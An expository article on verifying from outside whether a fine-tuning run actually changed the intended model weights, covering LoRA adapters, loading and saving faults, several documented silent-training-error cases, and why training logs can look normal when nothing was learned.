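# Checking from outside whether a training run changed the parameters it claims to have changed

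## What a training run claims to change

A neural network turns an input into an output using a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts. Most organisations that use large language models start from a base model that someone else has trained and train it further on their own examples, which is called fine-tuning. When the training run ends, the trainer has a file of new weights and tells others that the model has learned from the data. Those people may want to check, from outside, that the run changed the weights it should have changed.

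Customers of fine-tuning services have the clearest reason to check. They send data and settings to a provider, which trains the model on its own machines, and they never see the weights of proprietary models such as GPT and Gemini. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a way to audit these services in *Trusting What You Cannot See*. They note that customers have fine-tuned hundreds of thousands of models through OpenAI's service alone, and that customers cannot independently confirm that the provider did the contracted work. Researchers who replicate a published experiment and get a fine-tuned model that behaves just like the base model need to know whether the method does not work or the training did not change the parameters as intended. Outside evaluators asked by a company or regulator to test a model that has supposedly had safety training need to know whether the model they were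 given received it.

### One training step

Researchers write much of their training code in the software library PyTorch, whose *A Gentle Introduction to torch.autograd* (2017) describes a single training step on a small image classifier. In the forward pass, the program runs an image through the network's layers to get a prediction. A loss function turns the gap between the prediction and the right answer into one number, the loss. The backward pass works back from the loss through the layers and calculates each parameter's gradient, which is how much the loss would change if that parameter rose a little. PyTorch stores each gradient next to its parameter.

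Up to this point no weight has moved. The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes, moves them. In its simplest form it subtracts the gradient times a small constant, the learning rate: with a learning rate of 0.01, a weight of 0.5 whose gradient is 2 becomes 0.48. Most optimizers also keep some memory of earlier gradients. Jin and colleagues write the general form as

(θₜ₊₁, sₜ₊₁) = Update(θₜ, sₜ, ∇θₜ, η)

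where θₜ stands for the parameters at step t, sₜ for the optimizer's memory, ∇θₜ for the gradients and η for settings such as the learning rate. The program then clears the gradients, takes the next batch of examples and starts again, often thousands of times. At intervals, and at the end, it writes the parameters to disk as a checkpoint.

Only the update changes the weights. The forward pass, the loss and the backward pass run the same way whether or not the update changes anything. The user receives the checkpoint, not the model in the trainer's memory.

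### What has to go right before a change reaches the user

Fine-tuning often leaves most of a model's parameters unchanged. In PyTorch every parameter has a flag, `requires_grad`. If the programmer sets it to False, the parameter is frozen, and the backward pass calculates no gradient for it. The PyTorch tutorial freezes a whole image classifier, then replaces its last layer with a new one for ten classes, which has 5,130 trainable parameters. It then passes the entire model to the optimizer, including the frozen parameters. Only the new layer changes, because the optimizer has no gradients to apply to the rest. The optimizer's list of parameters can therefore include many that training won't change.

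Flagging a parameter as trainable doesn't guarantee that it will change. The parameter also has to receive a gradient. PyTorch computes gradients by following the recorded operations back from the loss, so a parameter gets none if it wasn't used to produce the loss, or if it was used only in code where the programmer had switched recording off. The optimizer also has to hold the parameter. According to PyTorch's *torch.optim*, the programmer passes in the parameters when creating the optimizer. A parameter missing from that list can receive gradients for the whole run without changing. The same can happen if other software replaces a parameter with a new copy after the optimizer is created, because the optimizer still holds the old one. Each group of parameters can also have its own learning rate, and a group with a rate of zero won't change.

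A weight that training changed can still be lost when the model is saved or loaded. Inkawhich (2018), in *Saving and Loading Models*, describes the usual PyTorch checkpoint as a dictionary that pairs names with tensors (arrays of numbers, such as a weight matrix). He warns that if a program tries to keep its best model by storing this dictionary in a variable, it stores only a reference, so later training steps overwrite the "best" weights and the file ends up with the last ones. He also warns about an option, meant for partial loading, that makes the loading function ignore names that do not match. If the trained tensors have slightly different names from those the model expects, the loader skips them without an error and the model keeps whatever weights it had before.

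The dictionary also contains numbers that the optimizer doesn't update. Some image models keep running averages of their activations and update them during the forward pass. A checkpoint from such a model can differ from the base model's file even if no trainable parameter has changed.

### Adapters and their zero start

Much fine-tuning today does not alter the base model's own weights at all. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing each original weight matrix W and training two thin matrices, A and B, beside it. If W has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is far smaller than either d or k. The model computes with

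W' = W + (α/r)BA

where α is a constant that sets how strongly this addition, the adapter, counts. The saving is large. One such matrix in GPT-3 is 12,288 by 12,288, about 151 million numbers; at rank 4, A and B together have 98,304. Hu and colleagues adapted two kinds of matrix in that model and cut the size of a checkpoint from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

In the original LoRA method, A starts with random numbers and B with zeros. The product BA is then zero, so the adapted weights W' equal the original weights W and the model's output is unchanged. Hugging Face's *LoRA*, the documentation of the PEFT library through which many people use adapters, lists this initialization as the default and describes it as a "no-op". An untrained adapter is therefore a valid file that loads without errors, with the right names and shapes and plausible-looking numbers in A, but it has no effect on the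 model.

The zero start also decides which matrix moves first. Take a layer with input x and output h = Wx + (α/r)BAx, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to h. The gradients of the two matrices are

- for B: (α/r) g(Ax)ᵀ
- for A: (α/r) Bᵀgxᵀ

While B is zero, the gradient of A is zero too. In a healthy run, the first update therefore changes B, and A starts to change at the second. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* treats the early updates to A as irrelevant for this reason. However, many optimizers apply weight decay, a small shrinking of every weight at every step, which can change A even when its gradient is zero. A change in A alone is therefore poor evidence that an adapter has learned anything, and B is the better matrix to check.

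This holds only for the default initialization, and Hugging Face documents several others. PiSSA initializes the adapter from the main directions of W and subtracts the same amount from W to compensate. OLoRA and LoRA-GA also change the base weights before training begins. In MiCA, A starts at zero and B stays frozen, so a verifier who looked at B would wrongly conclude that the run had trained nothing. Anyone who inspects an adapter needs to know how the trainer initialized it.

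PEFT can also print the number of trainable parameters, which is 667,493 out of 86,543,818 in the documentation's example. This number counts the parameters flagged as trainable, so it is available before the first step and would be the same if the run then trained nothing. Imran Ahamed's *The DP-LoRA silent corruption* describes this happening in six adapter runs. The logs were normal and checkpoints were saved, but an adapter weight still had its starting value afterward.

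### Three claims in one sentence

"We fine-tuned this model on that data" usually stands for three separate claims:

- The change claim: the parameters that the trainer meant to change now differ from their starting values.
- The isolation claim: every other parameter is exactly as it was.
- The provenance claim: the new values came from the stated starting point, data and procedure.

In Jin and colleagues' formal statement, the provenance claim is that training a starting model θ₀ for T steps on a given dataset with given settings produces the delivered checkpoint. The customer knows and trusts the hash of θ₀, a short fingerprint of the file. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) defines its target in much the same way, with a public starting model and a published commitment that binds the trainer to one dataset.

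The change claim is the weakest of these. Adding random noise to the right matrices would make it true without teaching the model anything. The change and isolation claims can also both be true while the provenance claim is false. Jin and colleagues imagine a customer who pays for three passes over 100,000 examples and gets one pass over 50,000. The right weights changed and the others didn't, but the provider did only a sixth of the work.

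Showing that an adapter came from the stated code and data does not show that training changed it. Suppose a fault in the training code leaves B at zero. The untouched adapter is still the product of that code and data, so a verifier who faithfully reruns everything will reproduce the fault, get the same adapter, and confirm the trainer's account.

How much the isolation claim matters depends on the kind of training. A run that trains every parameter has no frozen parameters for the claim to cover. With an adapter, the claim matters because the customer expects to recover the base model by removing the adapter, and a provider who quietly edited a base weight has broken that promise. Merging makes the claim harder to check, because the trainer may add the adapter's update BA into the base matrix W and deliver only the full-size sum, so the recipient can't see the two parts separately.

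Publishing the code and data does not prove that they produced a given set of weights. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, point out that the same code and data can yield different weights from one run to the next, so an auditor who reruns the training and gets different weights has not shown that the developer's claim is false. The auditor also has to decide how much difference to tolerate, which is the hard part.

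### What the verifier has to work with

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access: black-box access, where an auditor can only send queries and read the answers; white-box access to weights, activations and gradients; and "outside-the-box" access to code, data and documents. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), white-box access also includes the source code and training procedure, but usually not the data. Because definitions vary, it is safer to describe a check on a training run by what the verifier has access to than by these labels.

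| The verifier has | It can | It cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Logs only | Read the trainer's record of loss, gradients and settings | Examine any weight |
| Query access | Compare the model's answers with the base model's | Tell which tensors moved |
| Both checkpoints | Subtract one from the other, tensor by tensor | Establish which data and procedure caused the difference |
| Code and data, with the checkpoints | Repeat some or all of the training | Expect an exact match in every case |
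| Supervised access to the machines | Watch the run, or have trusted hardware record it | Account for work on machines it does not see |

Having both checkpoints helps only if the "before" file is the real base model. Jin and colleagues therefore require the provider to publish a hash of the base model before it signs any contract, when it cannot yet know which customer it would want to cheat.

Outside evaluators often have only the kinds of access listed near the top of the table. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies. An audit at the lowest level typically lasts from a few weeks to a few months, and lets the auditor query several checkpoints and see some of the model's intermediate outputs and a limited amount of non-public information. The auditor can then compare behaviour before and after training, but cannot subtract one checkpoint's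 weights from another's. Companies have a reason to offer no more than this. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* observes that, costs aside, stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system.

### An honest mistake or a deliberate deception

A trainer who has made an honest mistake wants to find it, so they will hand over files and run tests on request. The mistake also stays the same whichever test is run. In this case, even the trainer's own printout of the weight difference is good evidence, as long as the code that computes it is correct and reads the file that users will get.

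A trainer who wants to deceive chooses what to show. Jin and colleagues describe a provider that cuts the training short or starts from a cheaper model than the contract names, and an employee who adds examples to the dataset to plant a backdoor (a behaviour that a secret trigger sets off) and deletes them afterwards. A provider might also train the model as agreed but answer the customer's queries with the base model. Jin and colleagues assume an attacker who controls all the software outside the protected hardware and knows exactly how the audit works. Against this attacker, a claim that the parameters changed is worth very little on its own, because the attacker can easily change them by adding noise, and even two checkpoints that pass every check may have no connection with the model that is serving users. Some checks have a narrower aim, such as vTune, a behavioural test that catches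 a provider that skips the training and returns the base model.

Many real cases probably lie between these. Aguirre and Millet expect competitive pressure to tempt developers, without malice, to under-report how much training or how many unplanned changes went into a model. A verifier can seldom tell at the outset which kind of trainer it is dealing with. For example, a provider that skipped the training and one whose optimizer held the wrong list of parameters may both deliver the base model with every parameter unchanged.

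## Reported cases of runs that trained nothing or the wrong thing

A silent fault is published only if somebody notices a strange result and traces its cause, so published cases are a poor guide to how common such faults are. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) collects 88 silent training errors from bug reports, forums and accounts of industrial projects, and includes only errors with a clear diagnosis. About a third came from the user's own code and another third from the training framework. Most of the 88 left the user with a wrong or worse model. Four cases, one of them from this collection, are described in enough detail to trace the fault from the trainer's claim to the weights.

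### An adapter that kept its starting values

In late November 2025 a researcher fine-tuned language models on sensitive text, using LoRA adapters and differential privacy, a technique that limits how much a trained model can reveal about any single training example. The usual method, DP-SGD, alters the gradient before it reaches the optimizer. It shrinks each example's gradient gᵢ to a maximum length C, adds up the gradients of the n examples in the batch, and adds random noise:

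g̃ = (1/n) (Σᵢ clip(gᵢ, C) + noise)

The trainer chooses a privacy budget, ε. A smaller ε means more noise and usually a less useful model. The researcher used Opacus, a PyTorch library for DP-SGD, together with PEFT.

This account comes from Ahamed, who took part in the later investigation. The six runs covered two model architectures at three privacy budgets each and took about 45 GPU hours. The researcher expected the models to get worse as the privacy budget ε fell, but all six were unusable, and equally so at every budget. Since the amount of noise seemed to make no difference, the researcher compared an adapter weight from one of the checkpoints with its value before training and found that it had not changed.

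The evidence is one weight from one of six checkpoints, and some details are hard to reconcile with adapters that never trained. An untouched adapter with the default initialization leaves the base model unchanged, so the six models should have worked as well as the base model. However, Ahamed does not compare them with the base model, and "unusable" may mean only that they were no better at the task. The logged loss also fell, which is hard to explain if the weights did not change.

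Better evidence came in May 2026, when a user reported the problem to Opacus as issue 820 and attached a script of about thirty lines. The script loads GPT-2, adds an adapter, passes the model to Opacus, takes one training step and prints the largest change in the adapter's weights.

| Who ran it | PEFT version | Hardware | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter | 0.18.1 | GPU, model not moved there first | 0.00000000 |
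| Reporter | 0.13.2 | Apparently the same | 0.00010004 |
| Ahamed | Each minor version from 0.13 to 0.18 | CPU | 0.00010000 |
| Reporter | 0.18 | GPU, model moved there first | 0.00010000 |

The reporter suspected that PEFT had renamed the adapter's parameters between the two versions, so Opacus could no longer find them. Ahamed compared the source code of versions 0.13.2 and 0.18.0 and found that both declare A and B the same way. On a Mac without a GPU, every version updated the adapter, which suggested that the problem depended on the hardware. The script moved each batch to the GPU if the machine had one, but it never moved the model. Iden Kalemaj, who maintains Opacus, asked the reporter to add a line that moves the model to the GPU before switching it to training mode. A week later, the reporter confirmed that the adapter now changed.

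One extra line fixed the fault on the reporter's machine, but the explanation for why it worked is an inference. Opacus computes a separate gradient for each example using hooks, small functions it attaches to the model's parameters. Ahamed's explanation is that newer versions of PEFT can delay creating the parameters on the GPU until the first forward pass, after Opacus has already attached its hooks to earlier parameters that the model no longer uses. Ahamed doesn't describe checking this directly, for example by comparing the model's parameters with those in the optimizer's list.

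The PEFT version probably also matters, since the old version worked on the reporter's GPU and the new one did not. The CPU runs rule out a change in PEFT that breaks training everywhere, but not one that breaks it only on a GPU. Ahamed now recommends a fixed order: moving the base model to the GPU, adding the adapter, switching to training mode, and only then handing the model to Opacus. Ahamed also submitted a tutorial with these steps to the library as pull request 830. The steps go further than the single line that the reporter tested.

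Jiang and colleagues confirmed a fault of the kind Ahamed suspects, in a different library. A user who switched to Accelerate, which adapts training code to run on several GPUs, found that the model had stopped learning. The user had created the optimizer before the wrapper for multi-GPU training flattened the model's parameters into new tensors, so the optimizer still held the old ones. Jiang and colleagues found the mismatch by comparing the model's parameters with the optimizer's list. Running the same comparison on the script from the Opacus report would settle the cause of that fault.

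#### Did the adapter receive only noise?

Ahamed also writes that the gradient happened to be zero, so the model received only noise and the privacy guarantee held trivially. This cannot be right for the weights that the researcher and the reporter inspected. If every gᵢ in the formula is zero, g̃ is still the noise divided by n, which is practically never zero. The optimizer would have applied it, and the adapter would have drifted at random from the first step. The largest change was exactly zero, so neither the gradient nor the noise reached the adapter.

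Opacus may have added the noise to parameters that were still in the optimizer but that the model no longer used, which would fit Ahamed's explanation. The adapter would still reveal nothing about the training text, but only because training had not changed the adapter.

The same reasoning limits what the repaired runs show. Suppose the script used Adam, a common optimizer, with a learning rate of 0.0001. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so on the first step it moves a weight by

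learning rate × g̃ / (|g̃| + a tiny constant) ≈ ±0.0001

whether g̃ is large or small. Pure noise would therefore produce a largest change of about 0.0001, which is what the repaired script printed. Noise would move matrix A as well as B, although in an ordinary run with the default initialization A has no gradient at the first step. The repaired result shows that updates now reach the adapter. To show that the training text has any influence on them, someone would have to repeat the step with the noise switched off and look at B, or show that the finished model does better than the base model.

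Ahamed's tutorial provides some evidence of the second kind. On a small text-generation task, private training at an ε of about 7 lowered the score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference texts, by roughly 26%. A model trained on noise alone would probably have lost more. Ahamed does not report repeating the six original runs with the fix, so the only evidence linking them to the script is the matching symptom.

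### Frozen layers that trained and pretrained layers that never loaded

*VectraYX-Vision-1B* (Santillana, 2026) describes a project in which the wrong weights were trainable and other weights were already wrong before training began. The model answers questions in Spanish about screenshots of security tools. It connects an image encoder to a 22-layer language model with 1.04 billion parameters through a projector, a small network that converts image features into a form the language model can use. The preprint has one author and has not been peer reviewed.

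Santillana found five faults in one training stage, none of which raised an error. The stage was supposed to train the projector and a rank-16 adapter on the four attention matrices in each layer of the language model, about 17.8 million parameters out of 1,055 million. One fault was in bf16 rounding, two were in loading, one was in freezing, and one involved the learning rate.

#### The unfrozen language model

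One function in the training code made the whole language model trainable, and another then added the adapter without freezing the original weights again. As a result, a run that Santillana had set up as adapter training also trained the entire language model.

This run may have changed the parameters it claimed to change, but it also changed others. The count of trainable parameters would have made the fault easy to spot, because it would have been over a billion instead of 17.8 million.

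#### Random attention in every layer

The second fault was worse. Santillana's code added an adapter and then loaded a checkpoint from an earlier stage. Adding the adapter puts a layer's original query matrix inside a new object, which changes the matrix's name from `attn.wq.weight` to `attn.wq.base.weight`, but the checkpoint still had the old names.

With PyTorch's default strict loading, the program would have stopped with an error. Santillana's code used the non-strict option, which skips names that do not match. The loading function still returns a list of names the model expected but the file lacked, and a list of names in the file that the model lacked. The attention matrices were on both lists, under different names. A program that does not check the lists continues without an error.

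Non-strict loading makes sense here because a checkpoint saved before the adapter existed cannot contain the adapter's new matrices A and B, so strict loading would fail even if everything else were in order. But since the programmer expects some names to be missing, names that are missing by mistake go unnoticed.

The pretrained attention matrices did not match any parameters in the model, so attention in all 22 layers kept its random initial values. The run then trained an adapter on top of these random weights.

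Santillana confirmed this by measuring a matrix's norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a matrix with d rows and k columns whose entries are random with mean zero and standard deviation s, the norm should be close to

s√(dk)

The model's query matrices are 2,048 by 2,048. If their entries were initialized randomly with a standard deviation of 0.02, a common choice, each matrix would have a Frobenius norm of about 0.02 × 2,048 = 40.96. Santillana measured 40.9668. If the entries follow a normal distribution, the norm would vary by about 0.014 from one random matrix to the next, so the gap of 0.0068 is well within the range expected for an untrained matrix.

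The mismatched names and the measured norm together leave little doubt that the matrix held untrained values. Very different matrices can have the same norm, but the language model had already trained on about 65 billion tokens (pieces of text), and that much training would be very unlikely to leave the norm at its untrained value. The evidence that the problem affected all 22 layers is that the names had the same mismatch in each one.

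This fault could mislead a verifier whose "before" file was saved after the faulty loading. The random attention matrices would be the same before and after the run, as frozen parameters should be. Comparing them with those in the original language model would show the difference.

The code had the opposite problem when it resumed a run that already had an adapter. Such a checkpoint has the new names, so the program must add the adapter before loading the checkpoint. It loaded the checkpoint first, and 154 names were missing, not counting those of the image encoder. That number fits seven matrices (four attention and three feed-forward) in each of 22 layers. Santillana's repair checks whether the checkpoint has names ending in `.base.weight` to decide whether to add the adapter before or after loading.

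#### A change too small to notice

Santillana had also taken the learning rate, 0.000005, from a recipe for training all of a model's weights, and judged it 20 to 60 times too low for a rank-16 adapter. To measure the effect, Santillana divided the norm of the adapter's contribution by the norm of the matrix it was added to:

‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖

After 600 steps, the average over 88 attention matrices was 0.13%, and the largest value was 0.23%. The adapter had changed, so a test that checked only for any change would have passed the run.

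The percentage alone does not show that the adapter failed to learn, because a small change can still matter. Santillana raised the learning rate to 0.0001 and compared the two settings on a test of reading from images. In the test, the model reads nine text or number fields from synthetic screenshots, such as a search query or an eight-digit memory address, with 40 images for each field. A field passes if the model gets at least 60% of the answers exactly right and scores at least 40 percentage points higher than it does with mismatched images.

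The model passed the same two of the nine fields at the old and new learning rates, and adding more varied training data did not change the result. When Santillana replaced the image encoder and trained only a projector, the score on the memory address rose from 0 to 0.81. The old encoder was probably limiting the model, in which case a better-trained adapter could not have helped much with that field. The two fields that passed may not have needed the adapter, because the projector had already trained for 1,496 steps in an earlier stage.

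Santillana writes that fixing all five faults did not change the outcome, but the published comparison supports this only for the learning rate. The other results come from runs after the repairs, and there is no score for a model with random attention to compare them with. Each result also comes from a single run. Even so, a barely changed adapter and one trained at 20 times the learning rate both scored two of nine on this test, which shows how little a test score can reveal about the weights.

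### Trained weights that never reached the test

A run can also change many weights and then lose the changes. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) found this while trying to reproduce other researchers' work for *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*. The paper studies membership inference attacks, which are attempts to tell from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data.

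They audited SOFT, a defence against these attacks that Zhang, Cheng and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. SOFT selects the training examples that the attacks are most likely to identify and replaces them with paraphrases. Attacks are usually scored by AUC, the chance that an attack ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training data, so guessing at random gives an AUC of 0.50. Zhang and colleagues reported an AUC of about 0.80 against models they had fine-tuned normally and close to 0.50 against models protected by SOFT.

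Ertan and colleagues found three connected errors in the public code, as it stood in January 2026:

- The training program added a LoRA adapter and then marked every parameter in the model as trainable, including the base weights. The SOFT paper describes full fine-tuning without LoRA.
- When the program saved the model, Hugging Face's training software recognised it as a model with an adapter and saved only the adapter. The trained base weights were lost.
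- The program that ran the attacks expected a complete model. According to Ertan and colleagues, it found only an adapter and loaded the original pretrained model without it.

The code set the adapter's rank r to 128 and α to 256, so the scaling factor α/r was 2. For a weight matrix W with an adapter, let ΔW be the change that training made to W itself. At the end of the run, the model in memory used W + ΔW + 2BA, but the saved file held only A and B. The attacks ran against plain W.

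Loading the adapter properly would not have fixed this, because it would have given W + 2BA, which leaves out ΔW, although A and B had trained alongside it. Merging the adapter into the base weights before saving would have kept the whole change. Ertan and colleagues point out that the result would still not have been ordinary full fine-tuning, because two overlapping sets of parameters had trained together.

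This fault should produce the same score as a perfect defence. If a model never trained on the texts, an attack has no training effect to detect and should score an AUC of about 0.50. With the errors left in place, Ertan and colleagues reproduced SOFT's good results. They could not reproduce the AUC of about 0.80 for ordinary fine-tuning, because the code ran those attacks against the pretrained model too.

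That missing result is the most useful clue because an unprotected model that is easy to attack serves as a positive control, showing that the test can detect training when it has happened. Without that control, a result of 0.50 could mean either that the defence works or that there was nothing to defend.

The audit does not prove that SOFT's published results are wrong. If Zhang and colleagues measured 0.80 for ordinary fine-tuning, they must have used code that behaved differently for those runs, and they may have used it for the protected models too. Ertan and colleagues say they do not know how the original figures came about. They inferred what the attack program loaded from the code, the library's documentation and the scores. They do not report subtracting the loaded weights from the pretrained ones, which would have been a more direct test. For their own experiments, they removed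 the adapter from full fine-tuning, saved the complete model, checked that it loaded correctly, and kept SOFT's method of choosing and paraphrasing examples.

Jiang and colleagues traced another kind of saving fault in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models, where freezing parameters before setting up the library led to incomplete checkpoints. They also describe a fault in the training of BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters that was trained on 384 GPUs for three and a half months. Several GPUs held copies of the same small normalization layers, which should have stayed identical. The copies drifted apart because an error in the optimizer limited the size of the gradients on only the first GPU.

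The loss looked normal, and the BLOOM team took ten days to notice the error. Different parts of the model held conflicting versions of the same weight, which becomes visible only when someone merges the parts into a single checkpoint. Jiang and colleagues reproduced the error in a small model. After 4,000 steps, merging raised the validation loss by about 3%, because the merged checkpoint differed slightly from the model that had produced the training logs.

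### A new classifier frozen with the old layers

The remaining case, a much smaller one, comes from a thread on the PyTorch forum. Jiang and colleagues reproduced it as one of 20 silent errors for testing TrainCheck, their tool for detecting such errors. The user had given a pretrained image model a new final layer, or head, to sort images into the user's own classes. Training was supposed to update the new head while most of the old layers, the backbone, stayed frozen.

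Gwardys (2026), in *torchtest2*, rebuilt the error to test another checking library and identifies the cause: the user's code had frozen every layer except batch normalization, and that included the new head. A batch normalization layer rescales each channel of the data passing through it:

y = γ(x − μ)/√(v + c) + β

Here μ and v are the mean and variance of the channel over the current batch, and c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training can adjust only γ and β, two numbers per channel. The head, which the run was meant to train, kept its random starting values.

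The user saw nothing obviously wrong because loss and accuracy kept changing. Changing γ and β alters the features that reach the head, so training can improve the predictions somewhat even if the head is random. A second mistake made the problem harder to see. The code enlarged the images to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels instead of 224 by 224, about 21 times as many pixels, so each step was very slow. A user who sees slow progress in such a run can easily blame the images or just wait longer.

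The fault may have occurred because the program added the new head first and then froze everything except normalization, which would freeze the head too. PyTorch's tutorial adds the new head after freezing, so the head stays trainable.

Checking whether every trainable parameter has changed can easily miss this fault. In this run the head was not on the list of trainable parameters, so every parameter on the list could have changed. Gwardys ran several checks, and the one that raised a warning was to train repeatedly on a single batch and test whether the loss fell by a large amount. The corrected model reached the target, but the faulty one did not. Gwardys's version is a reconstruction, so this result shows that the mistake can impair training, but not how much it affected the original user's model.

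Comparing the result with the base model does not help much either, because the base model has no matching head or has one for different classes. The new head starts from random values, so it would differ from any head in the base model even if the program saved it before the first training step. To show that the head had trained, a verifier would need a copy of those starting values, which trainers who save only the final model do not keep.

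Gwardys also lists the opposite error, in the image library MMPretrain. The library froze the user's chosen layers only when the program switched the model to training mode, not when it first built the model. As with VectraYX's language model, the user's settings marked layers as frozen while the flags still allowed them to change.

### Where each change was lost

The faults in these cases occurred at five points between setting up a run and using its result. VectraYX and SOFT appear more than once because each had faults at more than one point.

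| Point in the process | Fault | What became of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to train | New image classifier frozen with its backbone | The head stayed random and only normalization parameters trained |
| Choosing what to train | VectraYX's language model left unfrozen | Weights that should have stayed fixed could change |
| Loading the starting weights | VectraYX's mismatched names | Pretrained attention was missing from all 22 layers |
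| Applying the updates | Opacus and PEFT in the wrong order (probable cause) | The inspected adapter weights did not move |
| Applying the updates | VectraYX's low learning rate | The adapter moved, but only slightly |
| Saving the result | SOFT's adapter-only checkpoint | The trained base weights were lost |
| Loading the result for use | SOFT's attack program | The tests used the pretrained model |

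A check can catch only faults that occurred before it was run. In the SOFT code, an in-memory comparison at the end of training would have shown changes throughout the model, and an inspection of the saved file would have shown a trained adapter. But the model that the attack program loaded was the same as the base model, so only a check of that model would have caught the fault.

The people who found these faults all had access to model weights or code. The Opacus researcher had the adapter's starting values, Santillana had the weights and the code, and Ertan and colleagues could run SOFT's public code themselves. A customer who could only query the model would have had much less evidence. In the Opacus case, such a customer would have had a model that was useless for the task, which can also result from poor data or too much privacy noise.

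## What training logs and the trainer's own account can show

A verifier who cannot get the weights can often get the training log, the list of numbers and messages that a program writes as it trains. The usual entries are the loss, the gradient norm, the learning rate, the number of trainable parameters and a message that the program has saved a checkpoint. Differentially private training also logs the privacy budget, ε. All of these can look normal even if the run did not change the parameters it claims to have changed, because none of them compares a tensor in the delivered file with its starting value.

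### What each entry measures

The loss is calculated from the model's outputs, so the loss logged at each step cannot show whether that step's update changed any parameters. Hugging Face's *Trainer features* explains this calculation for Trainer, a widely used training program.

The logged figure can also be wrong when the training is correct. In *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks*, Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021) went through 1,168 closed bug reports about Keras, the main interface to the TensorFlow library, and found 77 reproducible silent bugs. In one of them, Keras computed the gradients correctly but reported the wrong loss, because it gave every batch's loss equal weight in the average even if the last batch was smaller. Given a batch of two examples with a mean loss of 10 and a batch of one with a loss of 9, it reported 9.5 instead of 9.67.

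The gradient norm is the square root of the sum of the squared gradients. The program calculates it after the backward pass and before the optimizer acts. A value above zero shows that at least one parameter received a gradient, but not which one, or whether the optimizer holds that parameter. If 88 matrices contribute equally to the norm and one of them stops receiving a gradient, the norm falls by about 0.6%, which is easy to miss among the differences between batches.

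The logged learning rate may not be the one the optimizer is using. Another Keras user set the learning rate to zero after the first step and printed it at every step. The printout showed 0.0, but the weight kept falling by about 0.1 a step, from 0.90 to 0.80 to 0.70, as it had at the original rate of 0.1. The optimizer was evidently still using the old value. In the opposite case, where the log shows an ordinary learning rate but the optimizer uses zero, the run would finish without changing the parameters it was meant to train.

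NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_automodel.components.utils.model_utils* shows that its training framework, AutoModel, counts the parameters flagged as trainable, as PEFT does. The count therefore reflects a setting and can change when no weight has. In a forum thread, *Missing trainable parameters in a loaded LoRA model*, a user saw 1,479,172 trainable parameters before saving a model and 1,184,260 after loading it again. The user found that the adapter was now frozen and only the classifier on top was still trainable. The difference of 294,912 is consistent with this, since it is exactly the number of parameters in a rank-8 adapter for two 768-by-768 matrices in each of 12 layers. The user blamed the saving function, but loading is the more likely cause, because PEFT freezes a loaded adapter unless the user asks for a trainable one, according to Hugging Face's *Models*.

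The count is still worth reading because it can expose a wrong setting. In NVIDIA's file, for example, a comment lists a model's image encoder as not frozen by default, but the code below it freezes the encoder unless the user chooses otherwise. A trainer who relied on the comment would tell a customer in good faith that the encoder had been trainable, but the count would be too low for that to be true.

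The same function prints a number that does come from the weights, the norm of all the model's parameters together. If a trainer printed it before and after a run, a difference would show that something had changed. It is too coarse for most adapters, though. Take a model with a norm of 1,000 and an adapter whose matrix B grows from zero to a norm of 0.1. If nothing else changes, the new total is

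√(1000² + 0.1²) ≈ 1000.000005

and the function prints only four decimal places.

Opacus calculates the privacy budget from a run's settings and a count of its steps. Opacus' *Privacy Engine* describes the figure as the budget spent so far. Opacus keeps a list of the noise level, the sampling rate (the share of the data drawn for each batch) and the number of steps, works out the privacy loss for each entry, adds the losses up and converts the total to ε. The calculation uses no gradients or weights, so an inert run gets the same ε as a working run with the same settings. The figure is still correct because ε is an upper limit on what a model can reveal, and a model that learned nothing stays under any limit. This is one reason the logs of the six failed Opacus runs could look normal.

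A "checkpoint saved" message shows that the saving function finished, but not which parameters it wrote. PEFT's saving function writes the adapter and its configuration, and may include the embedding layers, but it leaves out the rest of the base model. The SOFT code lost its trained base weights this way.

A bad score after reloading does not prove that weights were lost. Tambon and colleagues open with a tiny Keras model that had 100% accuracy on four examples before it was saved and 50% after the user reloaded it. They attribute the drop to changed weights. But the printed loss was zero both times, so the reloaded model still gave nearly all the probability to the right answer on all four examples. Probably the weights were intact and Keras miscalculated the accuracy.

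### How the loss can fall while a weight stands still

The simplest explanation is that other parameters are learning. Hugging Face's Trainer updates every parameter whose flag is on, and the *Transformers documentation* shows an option for training a whole layer of the original model alongside an adapter. One such layer is the output layer, which turns the model's internal features into a probability for each token. If a fault keeps the adapter from updating, the output layer can still learn and lower the loss. The log then shows real learning, but a verifier who opens the adapter finds its starting values.

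The weights may also have changed in memory but not in the saved file, as in the SOFT code. The loss measures only the model in memory.

The loss can even appear to fall when no weight has changed anywhere. Write ℓ(θ, x) for the loss of a model with weights θ on an example x. If the weights are fixed and every batch is a random draw from the same distribution, the expected loss at step t is

E[Lₜ] = E[ℓ(θ, x)]

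The right-hand side does not depend on t, so the expected loss is the same at every step. Real logs can still slope downwards. One reason is the order of the data. If the difficult examples come first, the loss falls as the program reaches the easier ones.

The other is smoothing. Many tools plot a running average, in which each new value is mostly the old one:

mₜ = β mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) Lₜ

Suppose a frozen model has an average loss of 2.5, the first batch has a loss of 3.0, and the log plots a moving average with β = 0.99. If the moving average starts at the first batch's loss, its expected value is 2.68 after another 100 steps and 2.52 after 300. The plot looks like a smooth, convincing learning curve even though the model has learned nothing.

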